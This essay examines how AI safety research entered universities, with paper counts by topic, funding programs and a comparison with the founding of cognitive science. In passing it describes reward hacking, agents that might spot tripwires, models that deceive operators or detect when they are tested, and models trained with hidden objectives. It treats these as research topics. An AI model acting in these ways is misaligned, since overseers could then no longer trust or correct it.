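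Meanwhile, universities have become more welcoming to safety research. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that academia is "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, 1,282 to 1,213. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, safety led 1,255 to 836.

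Over the six years, 97.1% of those safety papers appeared at the general conferences. By 2025, safety researchers therefore had a larger share of mainstream computer science than ethics researchers did, even though they had no established conference comparable to FAccT. But "safety" is a broad label in these counts, and only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal mainly with dangerous capabilities, deception, the control of untrusted systems or biological risk.

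## Which AI safety topics universities took in

Safety papers now outnumber ethics papers at the main AI conferences, but they cover a fairly narrow set of topics. Many are about robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile), interpretability, or learning from human preferences. Far fewer are about models that deceive their operators, the loss of human control, or the theory of agents. One explanation is that the more common topics had benchmarks (shared tests with a score) and conferences whose referees trusted those scores, while the others lacked both for years.

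A benchmark helped universities take in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, trace the topic to two papers, the first by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. Szegedy's group showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. A doctoral student could then download a public model and a public set of images, try a new attack or defense, and report the error rate. One graphics card was often enough, and any machine-learning referee could understand the result. Deception was harder to study in 2014 because no model was capable of deliberate deceit, there was no agreed way to score one, and no referee had studied it before.

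Whether universities take in an AI safety topic depends more on the kind of evidence it produces than on its subject. A machine-learning department will consider a question about almost anything if the answer is a score that other researchers can try to improve on.

### From worries to experiments

Six researchers, four at Google or OpenAI and two at Stanford and Berkeley, tried to bring older worries about advanced AI across that boundary. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend. They thought that superintelligence scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that researchers could study the same failures in ordinary systems. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office.

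The robot can fail in five ways. Its designers may give it the wrong goal, so that it breaks a vase on the quickest route across a room (a side effect) or closes its eyes to avoid seeing any mess (reward hacking). They may know the right goal but lack the time to check the robot's work often (scalable oversight). Even with the right goal, the robot may learn badly, by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration) or by using habits it learned in an office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

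Roytburg and Miller connect the first three problems to earlier arguments by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The table pairs each concern with the experiment that Amodei and colleagues suggested.

| Older worry | Cleaning robot | Suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence told to make paperclips destroys everything else | Breaks a vase that is in its way | Move a block through rooms full of vases, with no instruction to avoid them |
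| A system deceives people in pursuit of its own goal | Closes its eyes so that it sees no mess | Let an agent distort its own view of the world, and see whether it still does the real task |
| People cannot supervise a system cleverer than they are | Nobody has time to inspect every room | Learn Atari games while seeing the true score only occasionally |

Even the vase problem turned out to be difficult. One idea is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings, but the designers then have to define a change. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving a box, loses 1 for walking around the vase, and loses 2 for each object other than the box that changes. While it works, a colleague moves a chair, and the robot would lose 0.5 points by putting it back. The designers might compare the room with how it started, or with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still.

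| Robot's plan | Compared with the starting room | Compared with the robot standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Walk around it | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 |
| Walk around it and put the chair back | 8.5 | 8.5 − 2 = 6.5 |

Under the first rule, the robot undoes its colleague's work because it resists every change, whoever makes it. The second rule gives the right answer here, but standing still can be harmful, for example when the robot is holding something heavy. The designers also still have to decide whether a spinning fan counts as a changing object.

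DeepMind researchers turned several of these problems into small computer games in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, an agent has to cross a room without making irreversible changes to it. Two standard learning agents became good at earning the reward they could see but failed the games in which that reward left out part of what the designers wanted. The researchers expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with such problems. They wanted to create tests on which later agents could improve, and the games gave them a way to score agents on these problems.

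### What the restatement left out

An agent that pushes blocks has no model of its designers, so it cannot mislead them. A cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess fools its own sensor, whereas the older worry was that an AI would deceive people. Amodei and colleagues noticed this difference in 2016 when they proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a cheating system if it exploited them. They warned that a capable enough agent might recognize the trap and misbehave elsewhere, but none of the agents they could experiment on at the time would have done so.

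The Atari experiment also assumes that a true score exists but people rarely see it. If a system writes better proofs or legal arguments than its supervisors can, there may be nobody who can score them. Amodei and colleagues mentioned shutdown, the hypothetical candidate's dissertation topic, in a single parenthesis, where they called it an interesting problem in its own right and referred readers to other papers.

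The restatement still produced useful research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which reported an experiment close to the proposed Atari one. People compared pairs of short video clips of the agent, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. Companies later used the same method to train chatbots. This is probably the greatest success of the 2016 agenda, and it happened more in company laboratories than in universities.

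Two of the five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, barely needed restating. Amodei and colleagues noted that machine-learning researchers had already written a good deal about them, and much less about side effects and reward hacking. If the restatement had removed the barrier, we would expect work on side effects and reward hacking to have caught up, but the published counts suggest that it did not.

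### Counting the papers

Toner and Acharya, who worked at Georgetown's CSET, searched for safety terms in a map that clusters research papers by which ones cite one another. The search gave them 42 clusters, which they narrowed to eight by reading titles and abstracts. Three clusters were on robustness (6,154 papers), two on interpretability (5,004) and three on reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from people (4,039). Almost three-quarters of the robustness papers were in one cluster devoted almost entirely to adversarial examples.

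The map placed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* outside the eight, in a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI. It was the second most cited work in that cluster, behind Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya judged about 41% of the cluster, roughly 520 papers, relevant to safety. The map assigns each paper to only one cluster, so many machine-learning researchers may have cited *Concrete Problems* in papers assigned to other clusters. But six years after its publication, the papers most closely tied to it were still largely discussions of AI's future.

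The reward-learning clusters also contained less safety research than their size suggests. Much of the work was about robots that copy human demonstrations, and it often aimed to make a robot more responsive to its user. Universities had taken in a method that safety researchers wanted, but mostly for reasons other than safety.

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched for papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666, added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after reading them. Of the eight kinds of risk they identified, noise and outliers in data had the most papers. "Undesirable behavior", which includes agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, had the fewest. Searching for "robust" was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data,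 so that topic's first place partly reflects the search terms. The small number of papers on undesirable behavior is more informative, since reward hacking was on the 2016 list and still had few peer-reviewed papers by November 2023, when the search ended.

Silva and Oduro counted safety papers at ten conferences and found the same imbalance in newer research. Of the 2,182 papers in their count, 761 were mainly about interpretability, 422 about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), 398 about alignment training and only 14 about scheming and deception. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Its share fell because work on other safety topics grew, while the number of agent foundations papers went from six to about eight.

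The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, used the widest definition. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, and the annual number roughly quadrupled.

| Count | Safety papers | Share of the research it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya, world AI research | 15,197 | Under 1% |
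| ETO, world AI research, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Silva and Oduro, ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |

These totals differ mainly because the counts use different definitions. Silva and Oduro, for example, left out most work on the robustness of narrow systems such as image classifiers, which was the largest category in Toner and Acharya's map. The order of topics varies much less between counts, and deception and control rank near the bottom in every count that included them.

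### Universities and companies

Most of these counts do not record where the authors worked. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best direct comparison of universities and companies. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). A language model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

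Universities wrote about two-thirds of the safety papers, although safety made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The citation gap is probably larger than Strauss and colleagues measured, because their data omitted OpenAI's main paper on training language models with human feedback, which had 13,000 citations.

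The companies' influence came mostly from work on alignment training and on testing models before release. Universities produced most of the research on bias and misinformation. On misinformation, they had 53 papers and the companies had 8, after adjustment for shared authorship. Six well-known universities can't represent all the others, but ETO's much broader data also show both companies and universities among the largest producers, with Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the top three.

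Some topics had little support from either universities or companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines what companies publish and what they stand to gain from it. It names three areas with few or no company papers and little prospect of more: safety in groups of interacting AI systems, designing systems to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. IAPS thought these areas might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. Yet Silva and Oduro found only 19 conference papers on groups of interacting systems and three on model organisms. IAPS was probably too pessimistic about company work on model organisms, since in 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model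 with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it.

### Cost, access, pay or boundaries?

Department boundaries are only one possible reason for this pattern. Computing is also expensive, companies control the most capable models and pay researchers far more than universities do, and funders have their own preferences. Comparing topics that differ in only some of these respects helps separate the causes.

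Computing cost keeps universities from training the largest models, but it affects the size of their experiments more than their choice of topics. Alignment training, which sounds like the most expensive topic on the list, had 398 conference papers, partly because researchers can cheaply adjust a small, freely available model.

Access to company data matters most for research on how people use AI products, because companies hold the records of conversations, failures and safety incidents. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships often let the company approve publications, and they found only four papers on the filters and moderation systems that companies place around their models. A sociology department and a computer science department would face the same obstacle, so changing the boundary between them would not help.

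Access to models is a weaker explanation for the shortage of work on deception, since red-teamers and researchers of deception can use the same public models. Even so, there were 422 papers on red-teaming and 14 on scheming and deception. A red-teamer can report how often an attack produced a forbidden answer, but someone who studies deception has to show that the model "knew" the truth and said something else, and there is no agreed test for that. This is why Levinstein and Herrmann's work on lie detectors needed both experiments and the philosophy of mind. Timing must also explain part of the gap, since models only recently became capable of the behavior, and some of the newest work appears as preprints or company reports that a conference count misses.

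Interpretability and alignment training are among the largest AI safety topics at universities, even though company salaries draw away people who can train and inspect large models. These topics should have suffered most if pay decided what universities studied, which suggests that it did not. Losing people to companies may leave fewer professors to supervise the work without changing what students want to work on.

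Agent foundations is the clearest evidence that disciplinary boundaries matter, because theorists need little computing, no access to secret models and no company salary, yet the field produced only 37 papers in six years. Reviews of MIRI's work suggest that the low count may be partly due to the quality of the research and doubts about its relevance. Conferences focused on experiments were also never a natural place to publish it.

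Strauss and colleagues attribute the lack of research on products in use to commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that locates danger in the model itself. They think this philosophy spread from companies into academic centers such as CHAI, although CHAI's founder had been writing about the problem independently. Concern about catastrophe would favor work on deception and control, where the counts are lowest, while commercial interest would favor alignment training, which makes products more useful.

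### Who won the recent grants?

Funders have begun to pay universities to study the neglected topics. Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, calls academics "underleveraged" in this area. It argues in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that companies have weak incentives to do basic safety research whose benefits are spread widely or arrive late. Of the 47 projects featured there, five mention interacting AI systems in their titles and one concerns model organisms. IAPS identified both topics as gaps. Another project examines whether models behave differently when someone is watching. Nearly all the titles would suit a computer science department, as expected from a technical research program.

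The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to recruit more widely through its Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025. The institute said in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* that it needed researchers from many fields "who may never have considered this topic before". Applicants had six weeks to submit a first proposal, and those on the shortlist then spent four weeks improving it with a sponsor from the institute. A newcomer from economics could therefore get help that few departments could have provided in restating a familiar method as alignment research.

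The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Of these, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants, a success rate of at most 7.5%. Governments, charities and AI companies were among the funders, who provided £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total.

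The AI Alignment Project's awardees include economists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply information design, the study of how people's knowledge affects their choices, to AI systems that can remember or deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that Benjamin Van Roy, an editor of the Alignment Journal, will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi, who works in statistics and electrical engineering, leads a separate project on the data that agents need to learn people's real preferences.

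These winners come from several departments, but they all favor mathematical work. No lawyer, political scientist or philosopher leads any of the projects that the institute and Stanford described. The call was for ways to prevent harm from misaligned AI, so it favored people who could offer a theorem or a technique. Bergemann and Morris also hold named chairs, so they can spend a few years on AI without worrying about tenure. Jacobs would expect established disciplines to take up a new subject in this way.

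For younger researchers, the grants mostly fund temporary jobs. At the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute, three group leaders won funding to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. The money will pay five full-time researchers for two years, according to *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). The hypothetical candidate could continue the experimental half of her work there, but only for those two years.

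The next round is uncertain too. The UK AI Security Institute first said that applications would reopen in the summer of 2026. It later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

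## Cognitive science, an interdiscipline built by a foundation

The funders of AI safety are trying to build a field that spans several disciplines, as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, tried to do in the late 1970s. Sloan paid universities to connect the disciplines that study the mind. The resulting field, cognitive science, now has a journal, a learned society, some departments and many undergraduate majors. Researchers have had more than forty years to debate whether the effort worked.

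### Before the foundation

In the first half of the twentieth century, most American experimental psychologists were behaviorists, who studied only behavior because nobody else can observe a person's thoughts. In *The cognitive revolution*, the psychologist George Miller (2003) dates the birth of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. That day, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that proved theorems in logic, Noam Chomsky presented a new theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thought were parts of something larger.

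In 1960 Miller's colleague Jerome Bruner obtained a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, a dean provided space, and the Harvard Center for Cognitive Studies opened. It brought young graduates together with senior scholars, including the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Miller considers it a success because the young graduates became important psychologists who were willing to talk about the mind. But they made their careers in psychology, which already had departments.

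Private money had supported similar work earlier. Between 1946 and 1953, the Josiah Macy Foundation paid for a series of conferences where Norbert Wiener, who later wrote an early essay expressing worry about AI, met engineers, physiologists and anthropologists. According to *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?*, a history of the field's early years, federal agencies had taken over much of the support for basic research by then, but smaller private foundations paid for many of the activities that led to cognitive science. The movement was therefore already twenty years old when Sloan began funding it.

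### One meeting in Kansas City

The Sloan Foundation became interested in this work in 1976, after a successful program to support the new field of neuroscience. Two of its vice-presidents then wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind. Researchers at different universities had different names for this kind of work, and Sloan chose "cognitive science".

Miller heard about the plan in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington at the foundation. Klivington had talked to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and others at MIT, and was considering recommending that the foundation invest in AI. Miller argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that Sloan's money would then be spent on computers, and that AI was only one part of a larger movement. The argument was well received partly because critics were already saying that Sloan had become part of MIT's endowment.

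Miller proposed six disciplines, with psychology, linguistics and computer science as central and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy as peripheral. He thought the division between them was convenient for universities but awkward for understanding the mind, because each field had reached problems it could not solve without another field's help.

Sloan assembled a committee from these fields to describe the state of the subject and recommend what to do. It met once, in Kansas City. The members each knew their own field and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion, they were still unwilling to make judgments about any discipline but their own, so each summarized their own field, and Miller and two other editors patched the summaries together.

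Their 1978 report contained the field's best-known diagram, a hexagon with a discipline at each corner. The editors drew a line between two disciplines wherever researchers already had a well-defined subject that used the tools of both. Psycholinguistics connected psychology to linguistics, for example, and computational linguistics connected linguistics to computer science. They drew eleven of the fifteen possible lines. In 2003, Miller believed that respectable research existed for all fifteen.

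A second committee of experts reviewed the report, and Sloan accepted it. The foundation then gave several universities grants that they had to use to promote communication between disciplines. The University of California, San Diego (UCSD), MIT and Berkeley received grants, and Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school received a smaller one. According to *Book Reviews* (2017), a page that reviews two 1988 books on the subject, Sloan first committed up to $15 million and later raised this to $20 million. The larger sum is worth roughly $80 million today, less than half of what Coefficient Giving alone has given to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024.

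Seminars and symposia flourished for several years, and many scholars became familiar with work in other disciplines. Sloan did not follow up on the program, which Miller regrets.

### What lasted

The journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977, before Sloan had made most of its grants. Two AI researchers, Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak, founded it with two psychologists who leaned strongly towards AI, Allan Collins and Donald Norman. UCSD used Sloan money for a conference in La Jolla in 1979, which the organizers announced as the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. The society took over the journal the following year, so both could then rely on members and subscribers.

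A smaller conference at UCSD in June 1979 turned out to matter more. According to Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *History and core themes*, it brought together neuroscientists, psychologists, AI researchers, mathematicians and engineers who had been working separately on artificial neural networks, which most AI researchers had abandoned. Geoffrey Hinton, then a visiting scholar, was one of the organizers. Within a few years, a group around UCSD had popularized backpropagation, a method for training networks with many layers. Developers still use it to train AI systems. A funder could hardly have predicted this in 1978, and it is a strong argument for paying people from different fields to meet.

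UCSD opened the first department of cognitive science in 1986. Marta Kutas, a professor there, recalls in *Cognitive Science Honors the Memory of Jeffrey Elman* that the department grew out of intense interactions between researchers. Elman moved there from linguistics and at first wasn't sure he belonged. He later came to think that no topic was inherently inside or outside cognitive science, and that two people could study the same thing while one was better off in cognitive science and the other in another department.

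Undergraduate majors also spread, beginning with Vassar College in 1982, but they developed without a common plan. In 1993, fifteen years after the hexagon, the people who taught the subject were still discussing what a degree in it should contain, and the National Science Foundation held a two-day workshop on the state of undergraduate teaching in the field. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993) reports that eighteen invited professors and eight government officials attended.

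Miller credits Gazzaniga's small grant with starting what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought. Two other foundations, McDonnell and Pew, later funded the field. Pennisi, in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*, reported that they had put up $12 million, of which six institutions would each get $1.2 million over three years. More than a dozen universities competed. Dupont, in *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience*, wrote that a main aim was to support exceptional postdoctoral work that was short of funds.

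Unlike Sloan, McDonnell and Pew renewed some of their grants. The University of Arizona's center received another $1,022,510, according to the James S. McDonnell Foundation's *McDonnell-Pew Program for Cognitive Neuroscience ‘Center’ renewal support*. Gazzaniga had moved from Cornell to Dartmouth and then to the University of California, Davis, and the foundation's *Renewal for McDonnell-Pew Program in Cognitive Neuroscience Center* records $480,000 for his center at Davis in 1993. Like GovAI at Oxford, the center depended on one person, but its funder was willing to keep supporting him when he changed universities.

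### Did one field result?

In 2019 Rafael Núñez, a professor in UCSD's cognitive science department, and five co-authors used four indicators to test whether the field had moved from multidisciplinary to interdisciplinary work, in which the disciplines merge.

| Indicator | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' affiliations | All 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Psychology dominated, and under 10% of affiliations were with cognitive science departments or programs |
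| Citations | Journals citing or cited by *Cognitive Science* in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | The journal grouped with psychology |
| Faculty training | The doctorates of professors of cognitive science | Many came from psychology and none from anthropology |
| Curricula | Courses that degree programs required | No consistent curriculum, and no required course in anthropology |

Núñez and his co-authors concluded that psychology had absorbed most of the field and that cognitive science was "a textbook case of failed interdisciplinarity". They judged the field by a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a successful research program is built around a hard core of shared assumptions.

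Few of the critics disputed psychology's dominance, and some had better figures for it. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, had earlier counted the authors in the journal's first two issues of 1978, 1988, 1998 and 2008. The share who were psychologists rose from about a quarter to more than half, and she predicted gloomily that they would take over completely by 2038. Two issues a year is a small sample, though. Abrahamsen and Bechtel counted eight articles from computer science, six from psychology and one from both in the journal's first volume, from 1977, so psychology's share was already about 40%.

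Richard Cooper's analysis of submissions to the journal, which Gentner summarizes, is more reliable. Authors could list more than one field, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Field | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |

Psychology had therefore leveled off at a very high level by 2019. Computer scientists, who had written most of the first volume, were leaving. Gentner points out that many AI researchers now work in industry, on projects that don't require them to think about the nature of cognition.

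### Was merging ever the aim?

Gentner's main objection is that the founders never wanted a single theory. She asked two of them. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" in a single coherent view of cognition, and that physics and biology have no single coherent view either. Collins said he hadn't thought about the question. He and his colleagues had seen that AI, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues, and wanted a journal about the connections. Cooper also argues that many early researchers never intended to create one coherent field, according to the abstract of his reply on PhilArchive.

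These are recollections from forty years later, and the evidence from the time is mixed. *Where is Cognitive Science Now?*, the abstract of a later symposium, lists Collins's own 1977 editorial among the works that set a well-integrated study of the mind as the goal. Miller wrote in 2003 that he preferred the plural, "the cognitive sciences", but that the original dream of a unified science still appealed to him. The founders probably never agreed on whether to aim for a unified science, and they didn't need to while Sloan was paying only for communication.

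Gentner argues more persuasively that merging early would have been a mistake. In 1978 nearly everyone in the field assumed that the mind works by manipulating symbols, as a conventional computer program does. Neural network researchers rejected this, and fierce arguments followed, but the journal published their papers. A field that required shared core assumptions would have had good reason to turn these researchers away.

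Christian Schunn objected to the citation analysis because it used hierarchical clustering, which places each journal on a single branch of a tree. A journal that sends 40% of its citations to psychology and 20% each to linguistics, computer science and neuroscience would probably end up with psychology, next to a journal that cites almost nothing else. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, also notes that the core cognitive science journals formed an increasingly distinct cluster between 2000 and 2014. They moved further from traditional cognitive psychology, which is the opposite of what we would expect if psychology were absorbing the field.

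Schunn thinks the lack of a common curriculum may be sensible too. Psychologists have studied forgetting since 1880 and still disagree about its main cause, so psychology might also fail a test based on physics. A small department cannot be strong in six fields, and departments compete for students, so they specialize. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute leans towards psychology and Johns Hopkins towards linguistics. If every department had relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would have damaged them all. This is a good defense of the departments, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to know what a cognitive science graduate has learned.

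The absence of anthropologists is harder to dismiss. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, agrees that they are largely missing from the main journal but thinks the indicators exaggerate this. Anthropologists publish mostly in books, and those who study the mind often work outside anthropology departments. In one article she describes, more than half of the 51 references were anthropological, but only two came from anthropology journals. There are also far fewer anthropologists than psychologists. The American Anthropological Association has about 10,000 members, while the American Psychological Association has more than 118,000.

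Bender also examined the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which publishes collections of articles on chosen subjects. Anthropology or culture featured in 55 of its 442 contributions (12%) between 2009 and 2018. Some of these came from the largest collection, which discussed whether anthropology belongs in cognitive science at all. The editors also recruit work from outside the mainstream. Bender's figure is therefore evidence that editors can keep a small discipline involved if they work at it, while the main journal shows what happens when editors only select from what is submitted.

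McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues argued in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'* (2019) that the critics had used the wrong criteria and that research and teaching were both thriving. They all worked at Rensselaer, which has a cognitive science department, so they had an interest in the answer, as did Núñez and several of the other critics.

Núñez and his co-authors answered the eleven published commentaries in a single reply. They restated the distinction between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work, and said that cognitive science had begun as multidisciplinary and remained so. They still saw a marked imbalance between disciplines, no coherent core and no consistent curriculum, and suggested that the field reconsider its goals.

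By the end, the two sides largely agreed on what cognitive science is but disagreed about whether to call it a failure. For someone looking for a job, it matters more whether the field has departments that hire in it. Cognitive science has a few, though most of its researchers work in departments of psychology, linguistics or computer science. That is less than physics has but much more than AI risk research has.

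### Should funders buy posts instead of meetings?

One lesson for AI safety seems to be that funders should pay for academic posts and majors. Sloan paid for communication, and many of the seminars it supported ended when the funding did. UCSD's department and the majors lasted because students' tuition helps pay for them.

At a payout of 4% a year, it takes a $5 million endowment to cover a professor who costs $200,000 a year. Sloan's $20 million, about $80 million today, would endow sixteen professors. If four professors can teach a major with forty graduates a year, sixteen would be enough to start four small departments.

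UCSD's department grew out of years of conversations, so if Sloan had founded a department in 1978, it might have had nothing distinctive to teach. The same may be true of a new department in any subject where researchers have done little joint work. AI safety is further along than that, after two decades of workshops, forums and fellowships.

Cognitive neuroscience grew quickly on temporary money because psychology and neuroscience departments were willing to hire its postdocs, new brain scanners gave the postdocs plenty to do, and government medical funding was available when the foundations stopped paying. Funding posts is therefore most valuable where no existing department wants to hire. In AI safety, this is true of agent foundations and some of AI governance, but not of interpretability, since computer science departments already compete for people who work on it.

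A funder who expects the most dangerous period in AI's development to come within five years would reasonably choose fellowships, which support many people now, over an endowed chair, which supports one person at a time for thirty years.

### Will machine learning absorb AI safety?

One strong discipline may also absorb the others, as psychology did in cognitive science. Gentner attributes this to a "rich get richer" effect, in which people recognize excellent work more easily in their own field. She complains that referees for the journal and the conference required every paper to include an experiment on people, which excluded good computer simulations.

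A small bias of this kind can add up. Suppose psychologists write 60% of the papers sent to a journal, and researchers in five other fields write 8% each. Referees accept 30% of papers from their own field and 20% of equally good papers from other fields, and the editor picks referees at random from the same mix of fields. A psychology paper has a 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 26% chance of acceptance, and any other paper has a 20.8% chance, so psychologists write 65% of the accepted papers. If the authors and referees in each later round have the same mix of fields as the papers accepted in the round before, psychologists' share of accepted papers rises to 71% and then to 76%.

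Machine learning is the strong discipline in AI safety, and agent foundations has almost disappeared from the safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. Referees there expect experiments on models, much as the psychologists in cognitive science expected experiments on people.

Psychology's share of submissions fell slightly after 2006 in Cooper's figures, which gives some reason to think that absorption has limits. Absorption can also do good. Gentner argues that contact with cognitive science made psychology a more interesting field, and psychologists can now publish theories of internal mental structures and elaborate computer models. An absorbed idea may also lose its label. Bender lists distributed cognition, the idea that groups of people and their tools can think together, among the concepts from an anthropological perspective that many researchers now regard as simply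 cognitive science. If machine-learning researchers took up corrigibility in the same way, forgetting who first worked on it wouldn't matter much.

An AI safety conference could adopt most of Gentner's remedies with little effort. She wants review boards to include members of every constituent field, symposium selection to give credit for disciplinary breadth, and an end to the demand for one particular kind of evidence. The Alignment Journal has taken some steps in this direction, though it doesn't cover governance.

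### Can AI safety succeed without merging?

Gentner compares cognitive science to six people who speak different languages and meet to solve a common problem. They are unlikely to invent a seventh language, but each can learn one or two of the others. She expects the most productive exchanges to involve two fields, or three at most, and the field's history supports this view. Psycholinguistics and cognitive neuroscience each join two of the six disciplines, and nobody has produced an equally successful field that combines all six.

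Research on AI risk also combines about six fields, and much of its best work joins two of them. The off-switch game came from economics and computer science, fairness research from computer science and law, and work on lie detectors from machine learning and the philosophy of mind. A funder could pay for this kind of work without waiting for a new discipline.

This lesson transfers less well to questions that need a single answer. A linguist and a neuroscientist can each make progress on understanding the mind for decades without agreeing, but people who design an off switch or a limit on training have to settle on one design. In Kansas City, each expert declined to judge the other fields and wrote a separate summary. That was honest and enough to win a grant, but a government that received six separate summaries as advice on an AI treaty would still have to work out which mattered most.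 AI safety therefore needs a few people who can make that judgment, even if most researchers stay in their own disciplines.

### Where the comparison fails

No company in 1978 depended on a theory of the mind. The companies that build advanced AI pay better than universities and have the models that safety researchers want to study, so they may draw people out of the field, as industry seems to have done to the AI side of cognitive science. But they also offer graduates jobs, which early cognitive scientists could not count on outside universities. AI safety could therefore last a long time with few departments, though it would then depend on employers with a stake in what it finds.

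AI safety also has a practical aim. Núñez and his co-authors judged cognitive science by its journals and curricula because the field's purpose was knowledge. AI governance would be a success if it led to a treaty that prevented a catastrophe, even if no two universities taught it the same way, but an excellent department would not be enough if its best work came ten years too late.

The funders also differ. Sloan wanted to connect research on the brain with research on the mind, but it did not need any particular theory to be true, and Miller persuaded it to widen its plan in one conversation. Many funders of catastrophic-risk research pay for the work because they believe advanced AI could cause a disaster. That belief gives them a reason to keep paying that Sloan lacked, but it also gives researchers an incentive to conclude that the danger is serious and outsiders a reason to doubt that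 conclusion.

Sloan's process also had a conflict of interest, since people from the fields that would receive the grants wrote the 1978 report. The foundation dealt with this by sending the report to a second committee. An AI safety funder could do the same, but it would have to look outside its own grantees for people who know the subject well enough to judge it.
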